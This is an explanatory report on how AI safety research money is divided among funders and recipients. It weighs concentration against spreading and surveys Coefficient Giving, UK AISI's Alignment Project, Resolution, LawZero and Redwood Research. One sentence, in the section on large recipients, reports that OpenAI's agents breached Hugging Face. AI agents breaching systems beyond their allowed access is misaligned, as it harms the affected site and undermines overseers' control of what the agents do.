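# Concentrating or spreading public funding for AI safety research

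## What it means to concentrate or spread research money

AI safety research is work intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies do some of it themselves. Public funding, broadly defined to include money from philanthropies as well as governments, pays for much of the rest. A funder with a fixed budget can concentrate it by giving larger shares to fewer people or groups, or spread it by giving smaller shares to more of them. For example, £10 million could go to four leading groups at £2.5 million each, or to fifty researchers at £200,000 each. Researchers often call spreading "dispersal", as in Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen's *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2019), a review of studies on the question.

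The choice between concentrating and spreading money matters more with grants than with most kinds of spending, because a funder has less control over a grant once it is paid. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) describes a grant as payment in advance for research whose results cannot be specified in a contract. A funder who offers a prize pays only for success, and a funder who signs a research contract can specify the product. A grant-maker can do neither, and cannot ask for the money back if the project fails. Once the money reaches the principal investigator (the researcher who leads the project and answers for the grant), the funder has given up much of its influence. It mainly influences the research by deciding whom to pay, and how much.

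### What the money buys, and why companies do not buy enough of it

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides technical AI safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures that still occur. Alignment researchers study how to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human oversight, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, defines the work in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings, and security researchers try to stop attackers from hijacking or misusing models. Costs differ greatly, since a mathematician working on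 alignment theory mainly needs a salary, while a team that stress-tests large models also needs engineers and a great deal of computing.

Companies have their own reasons to pay for some AI safety research, but much of the benefit goes to other people. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as a public good, meaning that it is open to everyone and one person's use leaves no less for others. A company that develops a safety method bears the whole cost but keeps only part of the gain, so each company is tempted to wait for the others. Azoulay and Li trace the same argument about basic science to the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, who made it around 1960. Competition adds to the problem because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing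 customers to a less careful rival.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agencies suffer, so they will pay something for a safer one. But the provider's fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies, so it may invest too little. The agencies themselves generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so the market does not underinvest everywhere. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, where the gap between private and public benefit is presumably wider.

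The case for public money is strongest for exploratory work, where the costs come early and the findings spill over to everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) contains a version of this argument, but as a strong suspicion rather than a measured result. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work also makes products more capable. The case for publicly funding that work is weaker because firms have every reason to fund it themselves.

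Companies and outsiders are also good at different things. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI assigned work that needs the most advanced models and heavy computing to companies like itself, and saw more room for outsiders in conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work. This is OpenAI's own account, and it favors the company by keeping experiments on the strongest systems in-house. Outside funding also makes research more independent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI companies through publicly available information, prefers philanthropic funders because a monitor funded by the companies depends on those it is watching. Routing the companies' money through an intermediary foundation does not remove that dependence.

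### Five ways for a budget to be concentrated

People who call funding "too concentrated" may mean that individual grants are too big or that the same few professors hold several each. Aagaard and colleagues consider only individuals and research groups, and treat institutions, regions and disciplines as separate matters. Bloch, Kladakis and Sørensen (2023), in *Size matters! On the implications of increasing the size of research grants*, connect these levels because larger grants can concentrate money on fewer researchers and in turn affect institutions, regions and disciplines.

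An invented example shows how far the dimensions can come apart. Both budgets below total £12 million.

| Dimension | Budget A | Budget B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each grant | £300,000 (40 grants) | £1 million (12 grants) | B |
| Grants per person | 5 each, among 8 people | 1 each, among 12 people | A |
| Institutions | 2 universities | 12 institutions | A |
| Topics | Interpretability only | 6 topics | A |
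| Funders | 1 | 3 | A |

Budget A makes forty awards, but they go to only eight researchers, who receive £1.5 million each, while no researcher receives more than £1 million from Budget B. A £500,000 limit on each grant would rule out every grant in Budget B and none in Budget A, so it is worth asking what a proposed limit applies to.

The choice of topics matters because projects can fail together. Suppose each of the forty grants in Budget A has a one-in-twenty chance of producing an important result. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 per cent. Azoulay and Li use this kind of calculation to argue that a funder should judge its portfolio as a whole and accept many individual failures. But if all forty projects rest on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption is wrong, funding forty is no safer than funding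 one.

Funders can also fail together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. Employees of those companies are important donors, and Chen suspects that other large donors are heavily invested in AI as well. Funders with the same exposure may be less independent than their number suggests. They can also share beliefs about which risks matter and how soon, or be based in the same country. *Signals in the Noise* places most AI safety philanthropy in the United States, with a smaller centre in the United Kingdom.

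### How a funder decides

Funders usually award grants in five steps. First, the funder issues a call, which may name a precise problem or leave the topic to applicants. Azoulay and Li give an American example of each. The energy research agency ARPA-E identifies a gap and invites proposals to fill it, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which dominates biomedical funding, mostly lets researchers propose their own projects. Applicants then submit a plan and a budget, and other researchers score the proposals in peer review. A panel discusses the scores and recommends winners, and the funder makes the awards.

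UK AISI's Alignment Project followed this pattern with an extra round. It drew more than 800 applications, which staff assessed for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants sharpen their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding, fewer than one applicant in thirteen. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, staff decided the size of each award case by case, combining cash, computing credits and expert help. Other funders use a lighter process. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call mainly for policy work, the Astralis Foundation told applicants that the first form should take under an hour and that it expected to decide within eight weeks.

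Research money can become concentrated without anyone deciding that it should be. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) notes that panels generally judge each proposal separately, on its own merit. If five strong proposals come from one laboratory, all five can win unless someone has set a limit beforehand.

Reviewers' workload also favors past winners. The average panel member for the European Research Council's Starting Grants looks at more than 100 proposals in a call, and the quickest way to sort that many is by the applicants' publication records. Past winners have better records, partly because of their earlier grants. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, in which recognition brings further recognition and money beyond what merit explains. Some funders now use partial lotteries, in which reviewers screen proposals for quality and a random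 draw then settles the order among those of similar merit.

Governments can also hire researchers directly instead of awarding grants. In this in-house research, which the NIH calls intramural, money passes from ministry to institute to laboratory director, who divides it among projects. Azoulay and Li argue that a director may know far more about the projects than a distant reviewer does, but is also easier for colleagues to lobby.

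### How people count the results

Most studies of grant size measure success by papers or citations. Counting papers is simple, but its main weakness is that a minor note counts as much as a major discovery, and a researcher can raise the total by splitting one finding into three papers.

Citation impact measures how often other researchers cite a paper. It is usually adjusted for field and year, because biology papers typically collect more citations than mathematics papers, and older papers more than newer ones. Citations give some indication of influence, but they take time to accumulate. Franzoni and Veugelers warn that counts over a short period undervalue novel work, which takes longer to find readers. Reviewers short of time sometimes use the journal's impact factor instead, which is the average citation rate of its recent papers. The impact factor has the same bias against novelty,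 and it mostly reflects other papers in the journal.

Averages are also harder to interpret when outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects account for most of the total value. If one grant in a hundred produces the method that everyone later uses, the results of a typical grant are almost no help in judging whether the funder did well.

For safety research, neither count measures whether AI developers adopt the work. A technique can be widely cited and still protect nobody if no company uses it. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

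### Average and marginal return

Much of the argument over concentration depends on the difference between average and marginal returns. The average return is a recipient's total output divided by its total funding, while the marginal return is the output that additional funding would add. The table gives figures for an invented laboratory as its grant grows.

| Total grant | Useful results | Average per £250,000 | Added by the last £250,000 |
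|---|---|---|---|
| £250,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| £500,000 | 7 | 3.5 | 3 |
| £750,000 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| £1 million | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |

Suppose a strong laboratory gets 10 results from £1 million, with each £250,000 adding fewer than the one before and the last adding only one. Economists call this diminishing marginal returns. Perhaps the laboratory ran its best ideas first, or its leader now spends the week managing staff. A weaker laboratory would get two results from its first £250,000. The strong laboratory has the better average, at 2.5 results per £250,000, but moving its last £250,000 to the weaker one would raise the total from 10 to 11. The funder should keep moving money as long as the weaker laboratory would gain more results than the strong one would lose.

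Economists often describe how output responds to funding with an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when funding rises by one per cent. Doubling a grant doubles output at an elasticity of one, but raises it by only about 41 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5.

This reasoning holds only when each grant is large enough to fund the work. Suppose the weaker laboratory's experiment costs £400,000 in staff and computing. A £250,000 grant would then be too small to run it, and the funder would have cut the strong laboratory's output for no gain. The minimum workable grant is the smallest sum that can fund a given kind of project. It may be a year's salary for the mathematician and many times that for the team testing large models, so a budget can be spread much more thinly over some topics than others.

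Funders rarely have the figures in the last column of that table. They know what each recipient received and published, so they can calculate averages, but even those may include papers that the researcher would have written without the grant. One remedy is the near-miss comparison, which compares applicants who scored just above a funding cut-off with those who scored just below it. Since the two groups were nearly alike beforehand, the grant probably caused any later differences between them. This estimates what money does for the applicants whom a slightly larger budget would reach. A funder weighing concentration against spreading also needs to know what the top laboratory does with its fourth £250,000, and the near-miss comparison gives little information about that.

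People who favour concentration argue that the best groups still achieve more with an extra pound than lower-ranked groups would, and that some projects are impossible without large sums. Those who favour spreading the money argue that big recipients are usually well past the point where an extra pound would achieve more elsewhere, and that nobody can predict success reliably enough to justify funding only a few groups. Others would award both large and small grants and test which mix works best, an approach similar to Azoulay and Li's proposal that funders run randomised experiments on their own practices.

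## Who pays for AI safety research and how the money is divided

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025, and the other funders on Manifund's list gave about $157 million in total.

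Manifund runs an open grant-making platform and is a small funder itself. It compiles the bulletin from public information and describes many of the numbers as best guesses. The table shows its figures as of 1 November 2026. The average grant is 2025 funding divided by the number of grants, and a dash means Manifund has no figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
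|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 232 | $1.8m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | – | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | – | – | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | – | – | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | – | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 88 | $390,000 | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | – | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | – | – | $40m |
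| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 27 | $370,000 | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0 | – | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | – | $10m |
| Manifund | $6m | 144 | $42,000 | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | 20 | $60,000 | $4m |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and part-time recommenders choose its grants. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, concentrates on academic research. The Transformative AI Fund succeeds the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects and announced in August 2026 that it was closing.

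The figures also cover more than research. Funders count policy work, training programmes and events as AI safety, and Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is its allocation for catastrophic risks in general, so some of it may go to biosecurity. Coefficient's figure for technical AI safety, security and building up the field was $351 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, groups model safety under "AI resilience" with defences against biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people. It said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

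Manifund lists both a 2025 total and a grant count for five of these funders, which together made 511 grants worth about $461 million. Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund made almost a third of those grants but gave less than 2 per cent of the money, so counting grants alone makes the funding look much more spread out than it is.

Most of the money is also hard to apply for. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. The six funders that Manifund marks as open to general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of the total in the table. Applicants can seek somewhat more than that, because Coefficient runs open calls on some subjects. One of them, Project Tailwind, offers founders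 of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

*We're building grantmaking.ai*, a pitch for a public database of projects seeking money, makes the related complaint that established funders suit large grants, repeat grantees and people they already know, and that many smaller projects fall below their threshold. Size cannot be the only obstacle, since Coefficient's grants start at $12,000. But in September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme of career grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with a far smaller budget.

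### Government and company programmes

Manifund's table includes no government programmes. The largest with published totals are British, and companies contribute to some of them.

| Programme | Total | Awards | Size of award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK AISI and partners) | £27m | 60 | £50,000 to £1m |
| Challenge Fund (UK AISI) | – | – | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK AISI) | – | 20 | – |
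| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59m | – | – |
| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | over $10m | 11 in one cohort | about $455,000 on average |
| Middle Powers call (Astralis, with Macroscopic) | about $10m | – | mostly $100,000 to $2m |
| AI for Science & Safety Nodes (Foresight Institute) | – | – | typically $30,000 to $100,000 |
| Safety Research Grants (Thinking Machines) | – | – | up to $50,000 in credits |

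The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government's funder of high-risk research, runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. Researchers start with the mathematics, designing a formal language in which people, and later AI systems, can describe a part of the world, state what a safe system must do there, and check a proof that a given controller does it. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 teams for this theoretical part alone. Oxford researchers lead three of them, and two leaders work independently of any university. The programme spreads its money across many teams, but they all contribute to one approach, so many of them could fail together if formal proofs turn out to be impractical for real AI systems.

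UK AISI's smaller schemes give the funder more control than an ordinary grant would. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, a staff researcher helps each shortlisted Challenge Fund applicant rework the proposal, and the institute then pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on agreed milestones. This arrangement is much closer to a contract than to a grant, which Azoulay and Li described as payment in advance. Paying in arrears protects public money, but it presumably suits a university better than a researcher with no savings to cover the first month.

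Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023 and combines money from those companies with contributions from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund received over 100 proposals and awarded 11 groups a total of more than $5 million. The recipients included the evaluation group Apollo Research and Morgan State University. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum then took over, so a body founded by the largest developers now directly manages money for studying risks from their products. It plans to spend what remains on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

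Some funders provide support other than cash. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers credits for its Tinker service to people studying the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines small grants with computing and office space in San Francisco or Berlin, and strongly prefers applicants who will work there in person.

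### The Alignment Project's one round

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. More partners joined, and by February 2026 the total was £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, but Manifund found no published amounts for their contributions.

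The first round's 800 or more applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff rejected about seven in eight at the first stage, before outside experts assessed the 101 full proposals in depth. About six in ten of those proposals won funding. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Without a count of applications by country, outsiders can't tell whether the selection reduced the range of countries or most of the applications came from those eight to begin with.

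Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000, somewhat more than the average SFF or Schmidt Sciences grant in 2025. That average probably describes few of the projects well, because the range runs from grants for a theorist to grants for an experimental team.

The subjects also varied widely. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems, including the question of what happens when designers make a system forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks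 them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, as does Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and UK AISI does not list the advisory board among those who judged the proposals.

In February 2026 the government and UK AISI both said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. It did not open, and by August the programme's website carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The institute gave no reason there, and said only that it expected to run further academic grant programmes. Researchers who had planned around a summer call could not tell whether the institute had run short of money, judged the first round a disappointment, or wanted to wait for results.

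### New money for the institute itself

Two months later the government announced a much larger sum for UK AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (24 October 2026) confirms an additional £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems, research their capabilities and risks, and develop technical standards. The Treasury's description of the £120 million does not mention grants to outside researchers. UK AISI expects to run more grant programmes, so it may still pass some of the money on, but the stated purposes mostly describe in-house research.

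Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the whole package at about £600 million. The largest item is a £165 million biosecurity initiative, which includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer that initiative up to £200 million in model credits. Another £130 million goes to cyber defence. Most of the package therefore pays for protection against misuse of AI or for British industry, and little of it clearly pays for research on making AI systems themselves safe. UK AISI's share is the most likely to fund such research.

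The £120 million is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. The comparison is rough, because the Treasury's money may cover several years and must also fund testing. But funding the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out would have cost about £18 million at the average award. The government has in effect chosen, at least for 2026, to concentrate its new money in one public institution. One advantage of this choice is that the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models, which few outside grantees could match.

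### How concentrated the field is

Coefficient gave 72 per cent of the roughly $566 million that the funders in the first table provided in 2025. Its share is still 56 per cent if only its narrower $351 million is counted and the full £27 million of the Alignment Project and £59 million of Safeguarded AI are assigned to 2025, an assumption that exaggerates the government's part.

The table gives an expected total of about $1.85 billion for 2026, with Coefficient's share falling to 54 per cent as other funders grow. Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each funder's share. Dividing one by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. That number is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, although there are thirteen funders.

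Even a count of three may be too high, because some of the funders share donors. Tallinn was SFF's only funder until Moskovitz joined the main round in 2026 and supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. Moskovitz was also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund that copies much of SFF's method. Judgement is less concentrated than money, though. SFF used twelve recommenders in 2026 and Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen evaluators, so a project that Coefficient's staff dislike can still get Moskovitz's money through one of those funds.

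New donors may change these shares again. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how highly investors value them, which is a version of Chen's question about a crash. To guard their independence, Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default gives its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. These rules reduce conflicts of interest, but they would not replace donations lost if share prices collapsed.

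The money is concentrated among recipients too, and became more so in 2026. In July, Resolution, a nonprofit only weeks old, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient. Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). At October's exchange rate, the grant is almost exactly the £120 million the British government promised its own institute.

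Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in firm funding and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment, alongside small and medium-sized experiments. Coefficient is its sole funder for now, and confirmed the grant six weeks after the two first spoke. The grant includes a small budget for Resolution to give to others.

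Redwood Research, the other large recipient, was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stan gives Redwood's grant as $36 million, while Manifund lists more than $70 million over two years. The two figures would agree if Stan's covers one year. At $36 million a year, Redwood would receive about as much as all 60 Alignment Project winners combined.

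Manifund notes that Coefficient's public database omits both grants, as well as a $10 million grant for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together the three recipients were promised at least $240 million, about as much as the $240.6 million total of the 75 grants that Coefficient's main AI fund had listed for 2026. Resolution and Redwood alone account for nearly half of the total across all 78 grants.

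That half overstates their share of the field, since Coefficient has probably made other grants that it has not listed, and the large ones may run for several years. Resolution's share of everything the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026 is 6 per cent counting only the firm money and 9 per cent counting the full amount. The largest recipient therefore probably accounts for between a twentieth and a tenth of the year's commitments. Recipients are far less concentrated than funders, among whom one donor couple supplies over half the money.

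The listed grants also grew larger. Coefficient's main AI fund averaged $1.7 million a grant in 2025 and $3.2 million in 2026, even without the three largest awards. SFF's average rose from $390,000 to about $550,000. Its 2026 round went to 114 organisations, so SFF grew mainly by making larger grants, though it also added recipients.

A research group can also start with a small grant and receive larger ones later. Timaeus, which later merged into Resolution, began with $143,000 in August 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. The money came from four people who each had a budget from Manifund to award on their own judgement. Manifund uses this example to raise money for the scheme, so it had a reason to choose a successful group.

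### What cannot be known

The estimates change a lot. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million for Longview that year, but the November edition projected $200 million. SFF's figure rose from $30 million to $64 million. Figures for past years also change, and Manifund's own count of its 2025 grants fell from 234 to 144 between the two editions. The totals also count some money twice, for instance when one fund gives through another.

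*Announcing Trace* introduces a longer record with the same weakness, a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003. It covers more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients, and the average grant is about $620,000. If the 2026 expectations hold, funders will commit about two-thirds as much in that one year as Trace had recorded for more than two decades.

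Manifund's *Trace* includes guesses for funders that do not report their donations, and an AI system assigned most of its subject labels. For example, *Trace* estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million over its lifetime, but matches only 9 per cent of that to particular grants. The other 91 per cent is of no use for studying how concentrated funding is among recipients.

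Government money outside Britain is a larger gap. UK AISI is the only government body on Trace's list of sources, so grants from American, Canadian and EU research agencies appear in the database only if someone else reports them. Canada's safety institute and its Institute for Advanced Research are among the Alignment Project's backers, but without listed amounts. Counting these agencies would lower Coefficient's share by an unknown amount. It would also require deciding whether a university grant for making machine learning more reliable counts as safety research.

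There are no targeted figures on how much is spent on AI safety research in China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites a tally by the consultancy Concordia AI of 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Most of this work is done at universities.

The largest missing number is probably what AI companies spend on safety in-house. OpenAI describes its investment in alignment research as heavy, but that description doesn't give an amount. If the companies together spend more than all outside funders, then Coefficient's 72 per cent is a large share of a fairly small part of the field, and a few firms decide most of what gets studied.

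## The case for a few large grants

Coefficient Giving is making larger grants because its leaders think they will do more good. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its grant-making in those areas writes that "where we have high conviction, we want to bet big from the start". Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It expects to keep turning down some good proposals so that it can prioritize its most important bets.

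Aagaard and colleagues found surprisingly few academics who study research funding and argue outright for concentrating it, and most of those who list the advantages do so to give a balanced account. The most committed defenders of concentration today are probably people who run or fund AI safety groups, though they borrow several arguments from older debates about science policy.

### Scale, stability and paperwork

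Many of the older arguments start from critical mass, the idea that a group below a certain size cannot do some kinds of work at all. If an experiment needs a biologist, a statistician and an engineer, funding only one of them yields much less than a third of the result. A larger group can also spread fixed costs, since a computing cluster needs about the same upkeep for forty users as for ten. *Economies of Scale and Scope in Publicly Funded Biomedical and Health Research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes these economies of scale from economies of scope, in which doing a wider variety of research in one place makes it more productive.

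Large grants may also change what researchers attempt. Defenders expect a group with stable money to take more risks, and to recruit people who would not leave a secure job for a one-year contract. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?*, which aims to help younger scientists, raises the idea of a lifetime limit on grants. It also gives an objection from a "well-informed friend" of its authors, who thinks that a big laboratory can put its members in a "bubble", away from the usual institutional pressures. It suggests that the occasional very large laboratory, like those of the biochemists David Baker and Jennifer Doudna, might be a great thing.

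Larger grants may also reduce paperwork. Critics of an NIH policy against concentrating funding complained that smaller grants would need extra scrutiny and lengthy peer review, according to a 2012 account cited by Aagaard and colleagues. Applicants might save time too. If a laboratory needs £5 million and one application in five succeeds, it would have to write about fifty applications to win ten grants of £500,000, but only about five to win a single grant for the whole sum.

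Making fewer, larger awards saves little paperwork if the funder still runs an open competition. The Alignment Project made 60 awards and turned away more than 700 applicants. With the same £27 million it could have made 15 awards of £1.8 million, but it would still have had to read all 800 applications. Concentration saves paperwork mainly when the funder approaches recipients itself, as Coefficient usually does, or commits to them for many years.

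### Unequal talent

Hicks and Katz make the most direct argument for concentration in *Equity and Excellence in Research Funding* (2011). They argue that funders spread money too evenly because they underestimate how unequal researchers are. Height, like many human traits, follows a bell curve, so most adults are near the average and none is ten times as tall as another. Research output is closer to a power law, in which the share of researchers with output *x* is *Cx*⁻ⁿ, where *C* and *n* are constants. Alfred Lotka proposed in 1926 that *n* is about 2 for scientific papers. So for every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three, and one with ten.

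Hicks and Katz argue that the people who allocate research money tend to assume that performance follows a bell curve. Experiments in economics also suggest that people dislike very unequal divisions, even when they accept that merit should count. A committee that sincerely tries to reward merit will therefore give the best researchers more, but not nearly enough to match their lead. If one researcher achieves ten times as much as another and receives three times as much money, the stronger one gets 30% as much per result. Hicks and Katz expect this to weaken the incentives of the very best scientists. The rewards they mean are money for equipment, students and junior researchers, not a higher salary.

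This argument has two gaps. Because of the Matthew effect, in which early success attracts further resources, using differences in output to justify further differences in funding is somewhat circular. Differences in output also reflect average returns, and a researcher who has achieved ten times as much may still do little with another grant.

A few huge grants aren't obviously the remedy. Hicks and Katz (2009), in *Research Performance and Resource Allocation*, suggested prizes, or a system of many separate competitions like the American one. Many small decisions might then add up to an extremely unequal result without any single committee having to approve it. They said this needed more research.

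When the NIH proposed in 2017 to limit how many grants one person could hold, a Harvard researcher compared funding talented scientists to picking a sports team, telling the *Boston Globe* that "you want Tom Brady on the field every time". Brady was the leading quarterback in American football. The NIH dropped the plan within about a month. But a fourth grant pays for other people and doesn't give the head of a laboratory more hours in the week, so the comparison works only if the head's judgement improves the work of everyone the extra money hires.

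Resolution, the nonprofit to which Coefficient promised $160 million, compares its plans to the custom of putting successful young professors in charge of larger laboratories, so that their sense of which problems matter guides more research. It hopes to do the same with AI systems, which can already run experiments and help with proofs but are worse than the best researchers at choosing what to work on. If that is right, AI could raise the value of an extra pound given to an excellent researcher, who could direct far more work without managing far more people.

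### Bets on single organisations

Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, and they aim to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They want to build one large organisation mainly because they expect different lines of research to fill gaps in one another. Timaeus studies how neural networks learn, which may show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for. Research on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, may identify that behaviour but depends on knowing what models are likely to learn. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) were three years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would have six exchanges in that time, while colleagues in one building could have six in a week.

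Security is the second reason. AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with outsiders who cannot protect them, and one security team can serve many projects. The founders add, "more crassly", that it is easier to raise money for a single large organisation. They hope eventually to raise at least ten times their initial target of $100–150 million. Easier fundraising helps Resolution, but it doesn't show that the money achieves more there than it would elsewhere.

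To reduce the risk that one large organisation will pursue only one idea, the founders plan to give a handful of research directors wide freedom over their topics, culture and hiring. They also believe that safety research at the AI companies has already narrowed to too few approaches, so an independent organisation with its own theorists might make the field more varied. However, all the directors will report to Geoffrey Irving, so a mistaken judgement by him could still affect every team.

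They also acknowledge that Resolution may hire experienced researchers, who are scarce, away from other groups, and that it does not plan to take on beginners who need much mentoring. Some of its apparent productivity would then be transferred from those groups. If it hired the five best people from five other groups, it would look excellent, but the field would benefit only if those five achieved more together than they did apart.

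Governments have made a similar bet on Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced C$300 million for it, though LawZero (2026) describes this as a commitment of "up to" that amount. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. The full sum would exceed Resolution's grant and be over a hundred times the largest award from the Alignment Project, which has also funded LawZero.

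LawZero bases its case for scale on computing. In *LawZero advances safe-by-design AI with support from NVIDIA* (2026), it called high-performance computing essential for training and evaluating the main parts of its Scientist AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, justified the investment differently, as a way to strengthen the country's own AI capacity and build AI "on Canadian terms". A government with that aim may prefer one prominent national institute even if many small grants would produce better safety research.

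A much smaller grant shows how far a funder will rely on one person. Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, is co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Coefficient approved its $10 million grant twelve days after their first conversation. The institute will bypass academic peer review to publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Coefficient defends such speed by arguing that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than the same money in two years. This argument will persuade a funder who believes that powerful AI is close, since a slow search for slightly better recipients could use up most of the remaining time.

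### A "CERN for AI safety"

The most concentrated option is a single international institute. Its supporters usually compare it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member countries share the cost of machines that none of them would want to pay for alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The GCSP finds the idea still ambiguous, since it can mean a centre for safety research or one that trains advanced models.

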